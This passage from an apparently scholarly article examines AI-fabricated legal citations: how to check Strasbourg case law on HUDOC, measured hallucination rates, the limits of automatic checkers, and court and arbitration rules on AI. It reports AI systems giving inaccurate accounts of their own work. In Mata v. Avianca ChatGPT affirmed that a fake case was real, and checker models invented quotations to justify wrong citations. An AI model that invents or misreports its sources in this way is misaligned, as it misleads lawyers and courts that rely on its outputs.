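The cursory check of HUDOC that the Chamber had in mind is therefore less likely to expose misused citations than invented ones, even though the misused ones can be more numerous. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, separates fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases. Its entry for one American appeal brief lists two fabricated cases and 13 misrepresented ones.

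### One judgment on HUDOC

Suppose a lawyer represents an asylum seeker who has slept in a park for months. The lawyer argues that a state can violate the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment by leaving asylum seekers destitute, and cites *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* [GC], no. 30696/09, § 263, 21 January 2011.

To check the citation, the lawyer types the application number into HUDOC, compares the name and date with those cited, opens the English text and goes to § 263. There the Grand Chamber held the Greek authorities responsible for leaving the applicant on the street for months, with no means of meeting his basic needs. The citation is sound, though the lawyer should probably add § 264, which contains the finding of a violation.

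Suppose an AI tool had wrongly given the application number as 30996/09. A lawyer who searches for that number will find nothing or a different case, and so will see that the name and number don't match. But a lawyer who searches only by name will find the genuine judgment and may never notice the error.

If the tool cites § 900 instead, the name, number and date are still correct. The lawyer will discover the error only by opening the judgment, which ends hundreds of paragraphs earlier.

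The tool might also give the correct case details and paragraph number but cite § 263 as showing that Greece had done enough for asylum seekers. A lawyer would have to read § 263 to discover that the Grand Chamber held the opposite. Reading the judgment will also expose an invented quotation, and searching the text for a distinctive phrase from the quotation is a quick way to check.

When someone checks a citation, an overly broad reading of the judgment is harder to spot than a contradiction this plain. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) discusses § 63 of *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The Court accepted that such papers could conceal outside messages and that checking large numbers of them would overburden prison staff, but it distinguished them from officially published books and periodicals.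 A government lawyer who cited § 63 to justify withholding a published book would be citing a paragraph about prisons, security and reading matter, but the distinction in it would count against the government.

A citation can also be accurate but out of date. In *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Court found no violation in Britain's refusal to recognise two transgender women legally as women. Four years later, in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber reached the opposite conclusion. Anyone who relied on the 1998 judgment today would misstate the law, even if they quoted it exactly.

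The Court's case-law guides help with this part of the check. According to *Query-driven Relevant Paragraph Extraction from Legal Judgments* (2024), the Registry maintained 28 guides to Convention articles and eight to broader themes, and updated them weekly. The guides refer readers to specific paragraphs, but they are selective, so a judgment missing from them may still be good law.

### Traps in Strasbourg case law

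Several judgments can share one name. In *Öcalan v. Turkey*, about the trial of the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan, a Chamber of the Court gave a judgment in 2003 and the Grand Chamber gave another in 2005. Both have the application number 46221/99. *Öcalan v. Turkey (no. 2)*, from 2014, concerns different applications.

A reader can tell the first two apart by the date, the "[GC]" mark or the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI), a code that courts assign to each decision. *echr-py*, a research tool for Strasbourg case law, gives the Grand Chamber's code as ECLI:CE:ECHR:2005:0512JUD004622199, which contains the date (12 May 2005), the type of document (a judgment) and the application number.

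When the Grand Chamber accepts a case, its judgment replaces the Chamber's, so a lawyer who confuses the two may cite reasoning that the Grand Chamber rejected. The paragraph numbers also differ, so a number taken from one judgment may lead to an unrelated passage in the other.

Language also causes problems, because many judgments exist in only one of the Court's official languages, English and French. Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *AQuAECHR*, built a collection of questions about Strasbourg case law and had to discard those whose citations did not lead to English documents. If a judgment exists only in French, an English quotation from it is a translation. A word search will not find it, and the lawyer should tell the Court who translated it.

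HUDOC also contains translations into other languages, which are not official texts. A Romanian lawyer might read a judgment in Romanian and have an AI tool translate a sentence back into English. The result could keep the meaning but not match the Court's words, so in quotation marks it would look just like a fabricated citation.

An accurate quotation from the correct judgment may still not express the Court's own view. Judgments summarise the parties' arguments before giving the Court's assessment, and dissenting judges add their opinions at the end. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a dissent and a controlling authority cannot support the same kind of claim. In the 2005 *Öcalan* judgment, *echr-py* found 139 citations, 24 of them in the judges' separate opinions. Paragraph numbers can also mislead, and Weidinger and colleagues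 had to filter out false ones that came from other documents copied into the judgments.

A failed search on HUDOC is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof. The European Court of Human Rights does not generally publish single-judge decisions there, and its *Copyright and Disclaimer* warns that it cannot guarantee an error-free site. A lawyer should search in the other official language, and try alternative spellings such as "Turkey" and "Türkiye", before concluding that a case does not exist.

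### How often AI tools get legal citations wrong

In May 2026 Fikfak told the Council of Europe drafting group that AI tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are for products from two years earlier. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three of the publishers' research tools and to GPT-4. They registered the questions in advance and reviewed the answers by hand.

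The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% include any answer that contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, even if every case it cited was real. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42%.

Fikfak's warning that hallucinations are more frequent where there is little case law has held up better. The Strasbourg court has issued only a few judgments on slavery and forced labour, for example.

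Newer measurements do not show a steady fall in false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default free model at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version of 2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These rates cover only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so misused citations would add to them.

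At 6.57%, a document with 30 citations would contain about two false ones on average. If the errors were independent of each other, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0657)³⁰ ≈ 87%.

At an error rate of 1.23%, it would still be 31%. Errors probably cluster where case law is thin, so some documents would have none and others many. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and current models may do better or worse. But a lawyer could reasonably expect a long document to have no errors only if the error rate were far below 1%.

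Models seem to make more errors when citing case law than when citing legislation. In AI answers to Japan's bar exam, a law graduate found errors in 66.9% of references to precedents but only 14.8% of those to statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on legislation, using the EU's data protection regulation and its Saudi counterpart, and always allowed them to answer that they were unsure. The open model GPT-OSS-120B still had a fabrication rate of 24%, though the scoring also counted a real but wrong article as a fabrication.

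Two studies have used Strasbourg case law, but neither measures how often a chatbot invents judgments when a lawyer asks it to draft observations. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases and asked it to reason as the Court would. They also gave it the list of judgments the Court had cited, so it had little occasion to invent any.

Every paragraph GPT-5.4 cited from the facts existed. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the Court cited about 13, and the Court did not cite many of the paragraphs the model chose. Giving a model the document seems to prevent invented paragraph numbers much better than it prevents citations to irrelevant paragraphs.

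Weidinger and colleagues tested older open models on Strasbourg questions from a collection of 1,116. When models searched the judgments before answering, their answers were faithful to what they had found. When the models answered first and a program then looked for judgments to attach, the citations were no better. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to add case law to a finished argument is doing much the same thing, and would be wiser to find the judgments first.

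### What automatic checkers can confirm

Automatic lookup should work well for Strasbourg citations because HUDOC is free and its documents have numbered paragraphs. In a July 2026 audit, *echr-py* matched 2,479 of 2,492 references to a HUDOC document using fixed rules rather than a language model. The references came from the Court's own records rather than lawyers' drafts, and the audit did not measure whether every match was correct. Still, the result suggests that a program could do most of the routine searching.

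American citations are harder to check because no free database is complete. Liu and colleagues tested models on 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of American case law. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5 flagged 25%, partly because it looked for evidence elsewhere.

The same study tested how well AI agents, which can search databases and read documents step by step, find different kinds of error. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, then added a smaller set of case summaries written by language models. The table gives the share of errors that two of the agents found.

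| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name and reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for nonexistent citations slightly overstates real-world performance, because the researchers used names of law reports that do not exist, while a chatbot would more likely invent a case in a real series. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. None of the five categories covers a real precedent that is no longer good law.

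Missing page numbers in the free American databases partly explain the poor result for wrong pages, and Strasbourg's numbered paragraphs would remove that obstacle. But models also make mistakes when given the right text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text of the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to a randomly chosen wrong case. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs.

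The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. One cited page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 approved it as support for a rule about reading statements in context. Its explanation included a sentence that the page supposedly "explicitly says", but that sentence was not on the page. Roughly two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented justification of this kind. A lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the page could easily believe it.

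Stricter instructions helped the models catch more errors but also made them reject more valid citations. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. If four of a document's 40 citations gave the wrong page, a checker with those rates would catch two or three of the four and wrongly flag about five valid citations. It would approve the other 33 or so, including one or two with the wrong page.

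That can still save time by showing the lawyer which citations to look at first, but it does not show which are safe to leave unread. Anyone choosing a checker, such as Charlotin's PelAIkan, should ask for separate results for each kind of error, because a high overall score may come mostly from errors that are easy to catch.

### Why a model cannot vouch for itself

Asking a chatbot whether its own citations are real is a weak check. If the model invented an application number because it had never learned the real one, it still lacks the real number when asked to confirm it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that drew wide attention to invented citations, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes.

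A citation is easier to check if the chatbot searches HUDOC, the Court's database, and links to the judgment. The lawyer can then open the judgment and confirm that the case exists without relying on the model's memory, but still has to read the cited paragraph.

A second model from another company may catch some errors that the first missed, but the two can share weaknesses. Raina and colleagues had three models from different companies and three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's legal reasoning. The models' thoroughness scores were fairly consistent with one another but correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The students' scores also varied, so their average is a rough measure.

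Good writing makes these weaknesses harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took a Polish legal exam and drafted a judgment with the help of a research system. All scored zero for their use of legal provisions, but the examiners rated their style and language very highly.

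## What international courts tell parties about using AI

Neither a chatbot nor an automatic checker can reliably verify a citation, so a person has to read the judgment. Courts can use their rules to assign that task, usually through a verification duty, which requires whoever files a document to check AI output against authoritative sources before filing.

A court can also impose a disclosure duty, which requires parties to tell the court or the other side that they used AI. It can require certification, a signed statement that someone has checked the citations. Or it can limit the use of AI in evidence. This is mostly a separate problem from invented judgments, because an AI-polished witness statement may misstate what somebody saw rather than what the law is.

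Of these, verification best prevents invented judgments from reaching the judges, because a lawyer can truthfully disclose that ChatGPT wrote the observations and still cite twenty cases that do not exist.

### The Caribbean Court of Justice

The Caribbean Court of Justice's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Court Proceedings* (2025) is a three-page practice direction that deals with nearly all of this. Adrian Saunders, then the court's president, issued it on 14 February 2025, and it took effect the same day. It covers every case before the court, including treaty disputes and final appeals. Lawyers, parties, witnesses and people who represent themselves must follow it. Parties would be unwise to treat it as advice, even though its opening line calls it guidance, because it contains bans and penalties and Saunders issued it under the court's procedural rules.

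The definition of generative AI covers any system that produces new text, images, video or audio in response to prompts, from general chatbots to products built for lawyers. Lawyers who pay for a specialist legal tool therefore still have all the same duties, which makes sense given how often Magesh and colleagues found errors in such tools.

Parties may use AI for court documents, which include written submissions, reports and most other material they file, but not evidence. Lawyers may use it to draft submissions, summarise legal arguments or do basic research. They must fact-check the output thoroughly, adapt it to legal standards, and independently verify any citation using reliable sources. People without a lawyer may use AI to draft submissions or learn about legal principles, and they too are responsible for checking the results.

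Everyone who uses AI takes full responsibility for the "accuracy, relevance, and appropriateness" of what they file. "Relevance" extends this duty to real judgments cited on the wrong point, so a lawyer can't defend such a citation by showing that the case exists. This standard is hard to meet for people without legal training, who can look up a case number but may not be able to tell whether the judgment supports their argument.

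The court may also ask people to show how they checked the output. The direction doesn't specify what form the proof should take. A list with a link to each judgment and the initials of whoever opened it would probably be enough, and it would take little extra time if made during the check. A lawyer who had checked nothing would have to invent the list, which is much more serious than carelessness.

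Nobody has to disclose in advance that they used AI, but the court may ask. People should then be ready to identify the parts of their submissions that AI "influenced" and explain how they made sure these were accurate. This test is vague, because a lawyer who asked a chatbot for counter-arguments and then rewrote the whole document might honestly not know which paragraphs it had influenced.

By default, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements, or other material that a party puts in evidence or uses in cross-examination. A witness's statement must reflect only what the witness knows. The ban also covers using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's evidence.

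The stricter approach to witness statements is reasonable because judges can search for a citation they doubt but can't look up a witness's memory. If an AI tool changes "I think the van was blue" to "the van was blue", only the witness can know that the tool removed a doubt, and the witness may not notice.

Read literally, though, the ban covers some harmless uses. A grammar tool that rewrites a clumsy sentence is rephrasing evidence. Machine translation arguably does the same, which could matter in a community that includes Dutch-speaking Suriname.

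Exhibits and annexures, the documents attached to an affidavit or witness statement, are an exception. In exceptional circumstances, a party may ask permission to prepare one with AI, perhaps a reconstruction of an accident. The application must describe the intended use in detail, name the program and its version, state whether it is open-source or closed-source and whether it has privacy features, and explain the expected advantages.

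The direction's guidance on confidentiality is weaker. It forbids people to enter sensitive, confidential or privileged information into "open source" AI tools. The drafters probably meant tools open to the public, since they also recommend secure platforms for confidential material. But a lawyer can run an open-source model on an office computer without sending the text to anyone, while a closed commercial chatbot normally sends it to a company's servers. A lawyer who followed the wording exactly could therefore choose the riskier tool.

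A breach may lead to a costs order against "the offending party", and the court may reject a badly prepared document or give it less weight. As with the milder Strasbourg measures, much of this would fall on the client, who would also pay the costs if "party" has its usual meaning. The threat to lawyers personally is quite mild, since the listed penalties do not include suspending them or reporting them to a regulator, though the direction does remind them of their rules of professional conduct.

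### The Qatar International Court

The Qatar International Court wrote its rule on AI after dealing with an offender. It is a national court and was not created by treaty, but it hears business disputes that often involve foreign companies, so its users resemble those of an international tribunal.

In *Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025), a lawyer who had used AI cited fake cases. *The QICDRC Practice Direction On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that the court found the lawyer in contempt of court for deliberately misleading it. But the court considered the lawyer's apology and the publication of the judgment a sufficient penalty.

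The Qatari court's response looks lenient beside the Strasbourg ban. The Strasbourg Court excluded a lawyer for two years without any reported finding of intent, while the Qatari court found deliberate deception and accepted an apology. Still, contempt is a serious finding on a lawyer's record. The Qatari court also published its judgment, so other lawyers can read its reasoning, whereas the Strasbourg Court has so far made only a summary of its reasoning public.

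Practice Direction No. 1 of 2026 followed. According to Williams, parties and lawyers must verify the facts and the law in all AI-generated material before they use it, and they breach their duty if they file fabricated or "unverifiable" citations. The word "unverifiable" seems to put the burden of proof on the person who cites the case, so the court would not have to prove that a chatbot invented a judgment nobody can find. A genuine but unpublished decision could therefore fail the test unless the lawyer supplies a copy.

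The court will disregard submissions that contain fictitious cases or legislation, or factual claims that go beyond the evidence. It may disregard all or only part of a submission, so it can still consider a client's sound arguments. It may also order costs, report the lawyer to a professional regulator or start contempt proceedings. The last two penalties fall on the lawyer personally, which is the main advantage over the Caribbean direction. The confidentiality rule is also better, because it depends on whether the platform is private and secure.

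As in the Caribbean, parties do not have to declare their use of AI unless the court asks. The Gulf Times reported that lawyers must carry out "verification and certification" of their sources before filing. Williams's summary includes no requirement for a signed certificate, so "certification" may mean only that lawyers vouch for their sources by filing them.

### Strasbourg without a direction on AI

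The Strasbourg Court does not seem to have an equivalent. None of the 11 practice directions in the September 2025 edition of its rules is about AI. They cover matters such as urgent requests, compensation claims, anonymity, electronic filing and the recusal of judges. The revision that the Court announced in July 2026 did not change this. In the Romanian case, the Chamber derived the duty to check AI output from general standards.

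The duty had already appeared in national law. In 2025 the English High Court held in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources. The Strasbourg Chamber later used much the same wording, including the phrase "authoritative sources".

The President could quickly issue a practice direction on AI under Rule 32. Lawyers already have to check the case law they cite, so the direction would mainly change what happens to a submission.

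At present, the President of the Chamber has to take a decision under Rule 36 § 4 (b) to exclude misleading submissions. Rule 38 § 1, however, excludes documents that breach a practice direction unless the President admits them. If a direction required lawyers to check every citation, unchecked observations would be excluded by default, and the Court would not have to find exceptional circumstances or even decide that the text was misleading.

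Governments would face the same default. Rule 44D probably doesn't cover the officials who represent states, but Rule 38 § 1 applies to written observations whoever files them.

A direction would also give lawyers in all 46 states one text to follow. The Chamber relied partly on Romania's Legal Profession Act, and lawyers from Norway or Georgia can't be expected to look there for their duties. They can learn the gist from the press release, but it does not bind the Court and gives little idea of how many unchecked references are too many.

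A serious drawback of the default is that applicants could lose their written arguments because their lawyer was careless, possibly over one bad reference in forty. Sending a corrected version might not help, because Rule 38 § 1 also keeps out documents that arrive after the deadline. The President of the Chamber could admit the corrected version, but would not have to. A drafter could avoid most of this harm by defining the breach narrowly, for instance as a failure to correct a false citation within two weeks of a warning from the Registry.

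| | Caribbean Court of Justice | Qatar International Court | Strasbourg Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the duty to check | Practice direction of February 2025 | Practice direction of 2026 | General standards of competence and prudence |
| Disclosure of AI use | If the court asks | If the court asks | No AI-specific rule |
| AI in evidence | Banned, except for exhibits with permission | Parties must verify it | No AI-specific rule |
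| Possible consequences | Costs; rejection of the document or less weight | Disregard of the material; costs; report to a regulator; contempt | Refusal of submissions; removal from the case; exclusion order |

### The drafting group and the French bars

The CDDH-TE, a drafting group of the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, is reviewing how the Strasbourg Court uses new technologies, along with new trends in the cases that reach it. The group first met on 11 and 12 May 2026, six months before the ban, and is due to report by 2027.

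The group's first agenda dealt more with the Court's use of AI than with lawyers' use of it. The Council of Europe's compilation of the talks includes presentations on automation in judicial systems and on the Registry's own tools. The part on litigation trends covers mass arrivals of applications, cases with many parties, and cases linked to armed conflicts. No talk has a title about invented case law. The ban may well make the subject a higher priority, but the group can only make recommendations, so any new duty for lawyers would have to come from the Court itself.

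One speaker, Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer who heads the French bars' delegation in Brussels, did address what lawyers should do. He accepted that AI can help with drafting, document analysis, cross-border cases and translation, but warned of bias, hallucinations, processing errors and undue influence on defence strategy. In his view, lawyers must keep complete control of the legal reasoning and systematically check whatever an AI tool produces, and they alone are responsible for the content, rigour and even the style of their submissions.

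That is very close to what the Chamber demanded of the Romanian lawyer, so it is harder to argue that the Court imposed a new duty on lawyers without warning. But it was one delegation's position, given in a talk to a committee, and most lawyers who appear in Strasbourg have probably never heard of it.

Pettiti also proposed a test for the Court's digital tools, under which they are legitimate if they improve access to a judge and the quality of the procedure, and objectionable if they create excessive formalism, technical dependence or inequality between applicants. The test also works well for AI rules addressed to lawyers. A duty to check Strasbourg citations against HUDOC easily passes because the database is free, but a duty to run every draft through a commercial citation checker would fail because some applicants' lawyers could not afford one.

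### UN staff tribunals and the EU courts

The UN Dispute Tribunal, one of the UN's staff tribunals, has already dealt with many false citations in one case, though nobody blamed AI in the order. In that case, *Pajtic v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), a former human resources officer was challenging a sanction. Judge Sean Wallace told both sides that their submissions were "sloppy" and gave examples of plainly wrong citations to case law and staff rules. The judge could overlook an occasional typing error, but nearly all the citations were incorrect.

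Wallace refused to search the case law for what the parties had meant to cite, and ruled that the tribunal would disregard every incorrect citation. The applicant's lawyer promised to correct his citations in the closing submissions, due nine days later.

This approach takes the tribunal very little time. The Strasbourg Court spent a lot of time verifying the Romanian lawyer's observations, while Wallace left the checking to the people who had made it necessary. The approach also applies whether a chatbot or a hurried lawyer produced the error. But somebody has to notice a false citation before the tribunal can disregard it. And if the lawyer garbles the reference to a genuine precedent and never corrects it, the client loses the benefit of that precedent.

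Another of Wallace's cases, the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Kebede v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), concerned a false statement of fact, but the lawyer's excuse resembled that of someone who files an unchecked AI draft. A supply assistant in Addis Ababa had failed to win a promotion and alleged retaliation. The UN's lawyer assured the tribunal that members of the interview panel had no prior interactions or conflicts with him. The tribunal had to issue two orders to get the panel members' names, and two of the four had had disputes with him.

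In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Marong* (2025), a lawyer explained that a colleague had drafted the sentence at issue and that he had reviewed the text without noticing it. Judge Wallace did not accept this explanation, holding that lawyers who put their names to a submission certify that its assertions are true, even if others helped to prepare it. They must make reasonable inquiries about anything they do not know personally, and must correct a statement if they later learn that it was false. On this view, a special certificate for AI would only spell out what a lawyer's signature already certifies.

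Wallace also claimed the power to bar lawyers from the tribunal. The lawyer objected that neither the tribunal's statute nor its rules of procedure grant that power. Wallace relied instead on a code of conduct that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2016, which allows the tribunals to issue orders to implement it, and on an appeal ruling that courts have an inherent power to regulate their proceedings. An earlier appeal ruling had stopped the tribunal from shutting the Secretary-General out of a case altogether. Wallace thought barring a lawyer was different, because the party can send another.

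The judge, Wallace, claimed the power to bar the lawyer but chose not to use it. No injustice had resulted, the lawyer said the judgment had badly damaged his reputation, and Wallace accepted his assurance that he had learned from the experience. The tribunal could not bar people who represent themselves, because they appear in order to protect their own rights.

The UN Appeals Tribunal may have overturned both rulings against the lawyer in 2026. Lee (2026), in *Amid UN80 Pay to Play Alleged by Staff to Inner City Press*, published letters from unnamed critics who report this. According to the critics, the appeal judges called the false statement highly regrettable but accepted that the lawyer had relied in good faith on the human resources department. The letters are openly hostile to the judges, so they are a weak guide to the judges' reasoning.

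If the account is right, the UN's appeal judges expect much less of a lawyer who passes on a false statement than the Strasbourg Chamber does. The two positions can be reconciled, because a lawyer often has to rely on the client for facts about what happened inside an organisation but can look up a judgment without help.

The UN Appeals Tribunal requires parties to attach a copy of every source they rely on, including judgments of other tribunals, but not those of the two UN tribunals themselves. The rule has nothing to do with AI, but it could catch many invented judgments, because someone who wants to cite a Strasbourg judgment there has to find it first. An honest lawyer who went looking for an invented one would discover the problem before filing. A dishonest or very credulous lawyer could still get round the rule. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers answered an order to produce the missing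 cases by filing text that ChatGPT had written.

Strasbourg could borrow the idea for national case law, which its judges are less likely to know, and ask for HUDOC links to its own judgments. These requirements would not expose a misused citation by themselves, but they would help the other side find one faster.

At the EU courts, private parties must have a lawyer, and those who are lawyers cannot represent themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's case-law digest for February 2026 describes a Spanish lawyer who brought an environmental case signed only by himself. The General Court, which hears many cases at first instance, asked him twice to appoint another lawyer and dismissed the case when he did not. Under recent case law, judges must give a party the chance to appoint another lawyer before they dismiss a case for this reason.

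The order was not about AI, but under the representation rule a professional other than the party answers for the citations in such a case. The rule does not ensure that the professional checks them, as the Romanian case shows. The practice of inviting a party to fix a defect before dismissing the case would also suit false citations, because the client seldom knows about them.

### Disclosure or verification

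The Caribbean and Qatari courts both require parties to check AI output, but to disclose their use of AI only if a judge asks. Other bodies, such as Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, make finer distinctions. The tribunal adopted a direction in August 2026 that covers when people must verify, explain or disclose their use of AI, according to the Law Society of Tasmania's *Administrative Review Tribunal Practice Direction Use of Generative AI in Tribunal Proceedings*.

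There is a decent case for requiring parties to disclose AI use from the start. The Registry's lawyers cannot look up every citation in every case, and they could use a label to decide which documents to check first. On the other side, a government lawyer with a deadline for replying would know from the first page that the citations needed a closer look. Perhaps someone would have noticed the Romanian lawyer's errors sooner if her observations had carried a label.

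A disclosure label becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI. Suppose 100 lawyers file observations, 80 of them have used AI, and all 80 admit it. Checking only the labelled documents would save the Registry a fifth of the work. But if ten of the 80 never check their citations, they are probably also the least likely to read or obey a disclosure rule. If those ten don't disclose, the Registry could spend its time checking the 70 careful lawyers' documents and miss the ten most likely to contain false citations.

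What lawyers would have to disclose is also hard to define. A Polish lawyer who writes her own observations and translates them into English with an AI tool has used AI on every sentence, but has run little risk of citing an invented case. If the duty to disclose covers her, nearly every document will carry a label. If it covers only research and drafting, lawyers will argue about where editing stops and drafting begins.

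Disclosing the use of AI might even harm the client. Fikfak told the Council of Europe drafting group that people tend either to follow an algorithm blindly or to discount its recommendations automatically. She was talking about people who use AI in making decisions, but a judge who sees an AI label on a pleading might discount good arguments in the same way. Detailed disclosure could also expose confidential work, because a lawyer's prompts often show which weaknesses in the case worry the lawyer most.

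Fikfak wants the Court to tell applicants whether and how it used AI in their cases, but does not ask the same of the parties. One reason to treat them differently is that an applicant cannot see how software affected the handling of the file, while anyone can look up the citations in a pleading.

A verification duty avoids most of these difficulties because it applies to the finished submission, however it was drafted. The other side can usually show that a citation is false with a search. The lawyer has to do the checking, which seems fair because the lawyer saved time by using AI.

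Nobody can tell whether the lawyer has complied until something goes wrong. Fikfak doubts that people supervise AI well, and her reasons apply to lawyers as much as to judges. Someone who has looked up thirty citations and found them all correct may only glance at the next ten. She also warns that people can treat AI as a moral buffer, a way of feeling less responsible for the outcome.

Certification might help, because it makes a particular person answer for the check. A false certificate is also easier to punish than carelessness, at least if the signer knew that nobody had checked. The obvious risk is that lawyers will treat signing as a formality. Charlotin's database includes *Hill v. Oklahoma*, in which an American federal judge found a fabricated case, a false quotation and a misrepresented case in a lawyer's filing in July 2025. The judge suspected AI, and the court's rules already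 had disclosure and certification requirements for its use. The lawyer got a warning. One case can't show that certificates generally fail, since the database records errors that lawyers made, not errors that certificates prevented.

A certificate would probably work better if it asked for something specific, such as a HUDOC link beside each citation. A lawyer can sign "I have checked all the citations" in a second, but will find it difficult to link to a judgment that does not exist. A link still does not prove that anyone read the cited paragraph.

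For written arguments, then, the Caribbean and Qatari courts seem right to put the duty to check first and questions about AI second. Most of the benefit comes from the duty to check, and asking about AI is more useful once a judge has a reason to ask. The answer can help show whether the lawyer made one slip or filed a whole document unread, and lying in reply would be a separate and worse offence. With evidence, such as an AI-enhanced photograph or an AI translation of what a witness said, judges need to know about the AI from the start, because the tool may have changed what they have to assess and they cannot look up the original in a database.

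## Fabricated citations in international arbitration

A standing court can write one rule on AI for everyone who appears before it, but nobody can do that for arbitration, because the parties choose the arbitrators and the procedural rules, often in a contract signed years before the dispute. Apart from lawyers' duties to their own bars, a duty to check citations exists only if the chosen rules contain one, the parties agree on one, or the arbitrators order one.

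Lawyers in the same case may also answer to different national bars. The 2026 rules of KCAB International (2026), the international arm of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, let a party choose anyone as its representative, including someone who is not a lawyer.

Filings are often confidential too, so the arbitrators and the other side may be the only people who see an invented judgment. A lawyer caught citing one can start another arbitration without the new arbitrators knowing about it, and confidentiality may make it harder to report the lawyer to a bar.

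### What arbitrators can do about counsel

The simplest response to a doubtful citation is to ask counsel for a copy of the case. Parties to large arbitrations usually file their legal authorities as numbered exhibits, and the Korean rules require copies of the documents a party relies on in its additional submissions. This practice, like a similar rule at the UN Appeals Tribunal, should expose many invented judgments before anyone files them.

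Arbitrators can ignore an authority that turns out not to exist and make the party responsible pay for the time wasted. The Korean rules let them allocate costs, draw adverse inferences and take other steps to protect the integrity of the case. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) recommends much the same measures when a party disobeys an order about AI.

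These powers don't fit counsel's invented citations very well. An adverse inference is a conclusion about facts, typically that a missing document would have hurt the party that withheld it, and a fake precedent is little evidence of the facts. Tribunals normally make costs orders against the client, because the client, not the lawyer, agreed to arbitrate.

Some tribunals can go further and discipline or exclude a lawyer. The London Court of International Arbitration's rules allow arbitrators to reprimand or caution a lawyer who breaks its conduct guidelines, which forbid knowingly false statements. In 2008 the tribunal in *Hrvatska Elektroprivreda v. Slovenia*, an investment case, excluded a barrister from the rest of the case because he belonged to the same chambers as the tribunal's president. The Korean rules allow arbitrators to refuse a new representative, but only to avoid a conflict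 of interest.

Removing counsel for careless citations would be riskier for the arbitrators, because the client could later challenge the award by arguing that it had no fair chance to present its case. A removed lawyer could still practise and appear in other arbitrations.

No published ruling seems to show an arbitral tribunal dealing with AI-fabricated citations from counsel. Charlotin's database has an entry labelled "International Arbitration", but it concerns the arbitrator's use of AI. Confidentiality probably explains much of the gap, because a tribunal would deal with the problem in a procedural order or a paragraph on costs that outsiders never see. In one of the closest public examples, a court in Dubai's financial centre noted AI-generated errors in a witness statement before pausing the lawsuit in favour of arbitration, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in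 international arbitration*.

Parties have a strong reason to check their opponents' citations, at least in arbitrations seated in England. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a party that takes part without objecting loses the right to challenge the award later, unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. Because looking up a case takes minutes, a party that fails to notice an invented precedent may be unable to challenge an award that relies on it.

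Fraud is a separate ground for challenging an English award, but it requires convincing evidence of deliberate deception. Carelessness, such as filing a chatbot's draft unread, is not enough. The Strasbourg Chamber put the whole burden of checking on the lawyer who cited the cases, whereas English arbitration law may leave the party harmed by the error to bear the consequences. That seems harsh on a small company facing a long list of authorities, though it does encourage parties to check their opponents' citations while the tribunal can still correct the mistake.

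### Guidelines and institutional rules on AI

Several arbitration bodies have written about AI since 2024. They have generally been firmer with arbitrators than with the lawyers who appear before them.

| Instrument | Parties and counsel | Arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| Ciarb guideline, 2025 | Disclose AI use if the tribunal orders it; a model agreement adds a verification duty | Consult the parties, verify AI output and make the decision themselves |
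| Silicon Valley guidelines, 2024 | No general duty to disclose; no use of AI to fabricate or misrepresent evidence | Analyse the facts, law and evidence independently |
| Stockholm (SCC) guide, 2024 | No specific obligations | Preferably disclose AI use in research and reasoning; never delegate the decision or the reasons |
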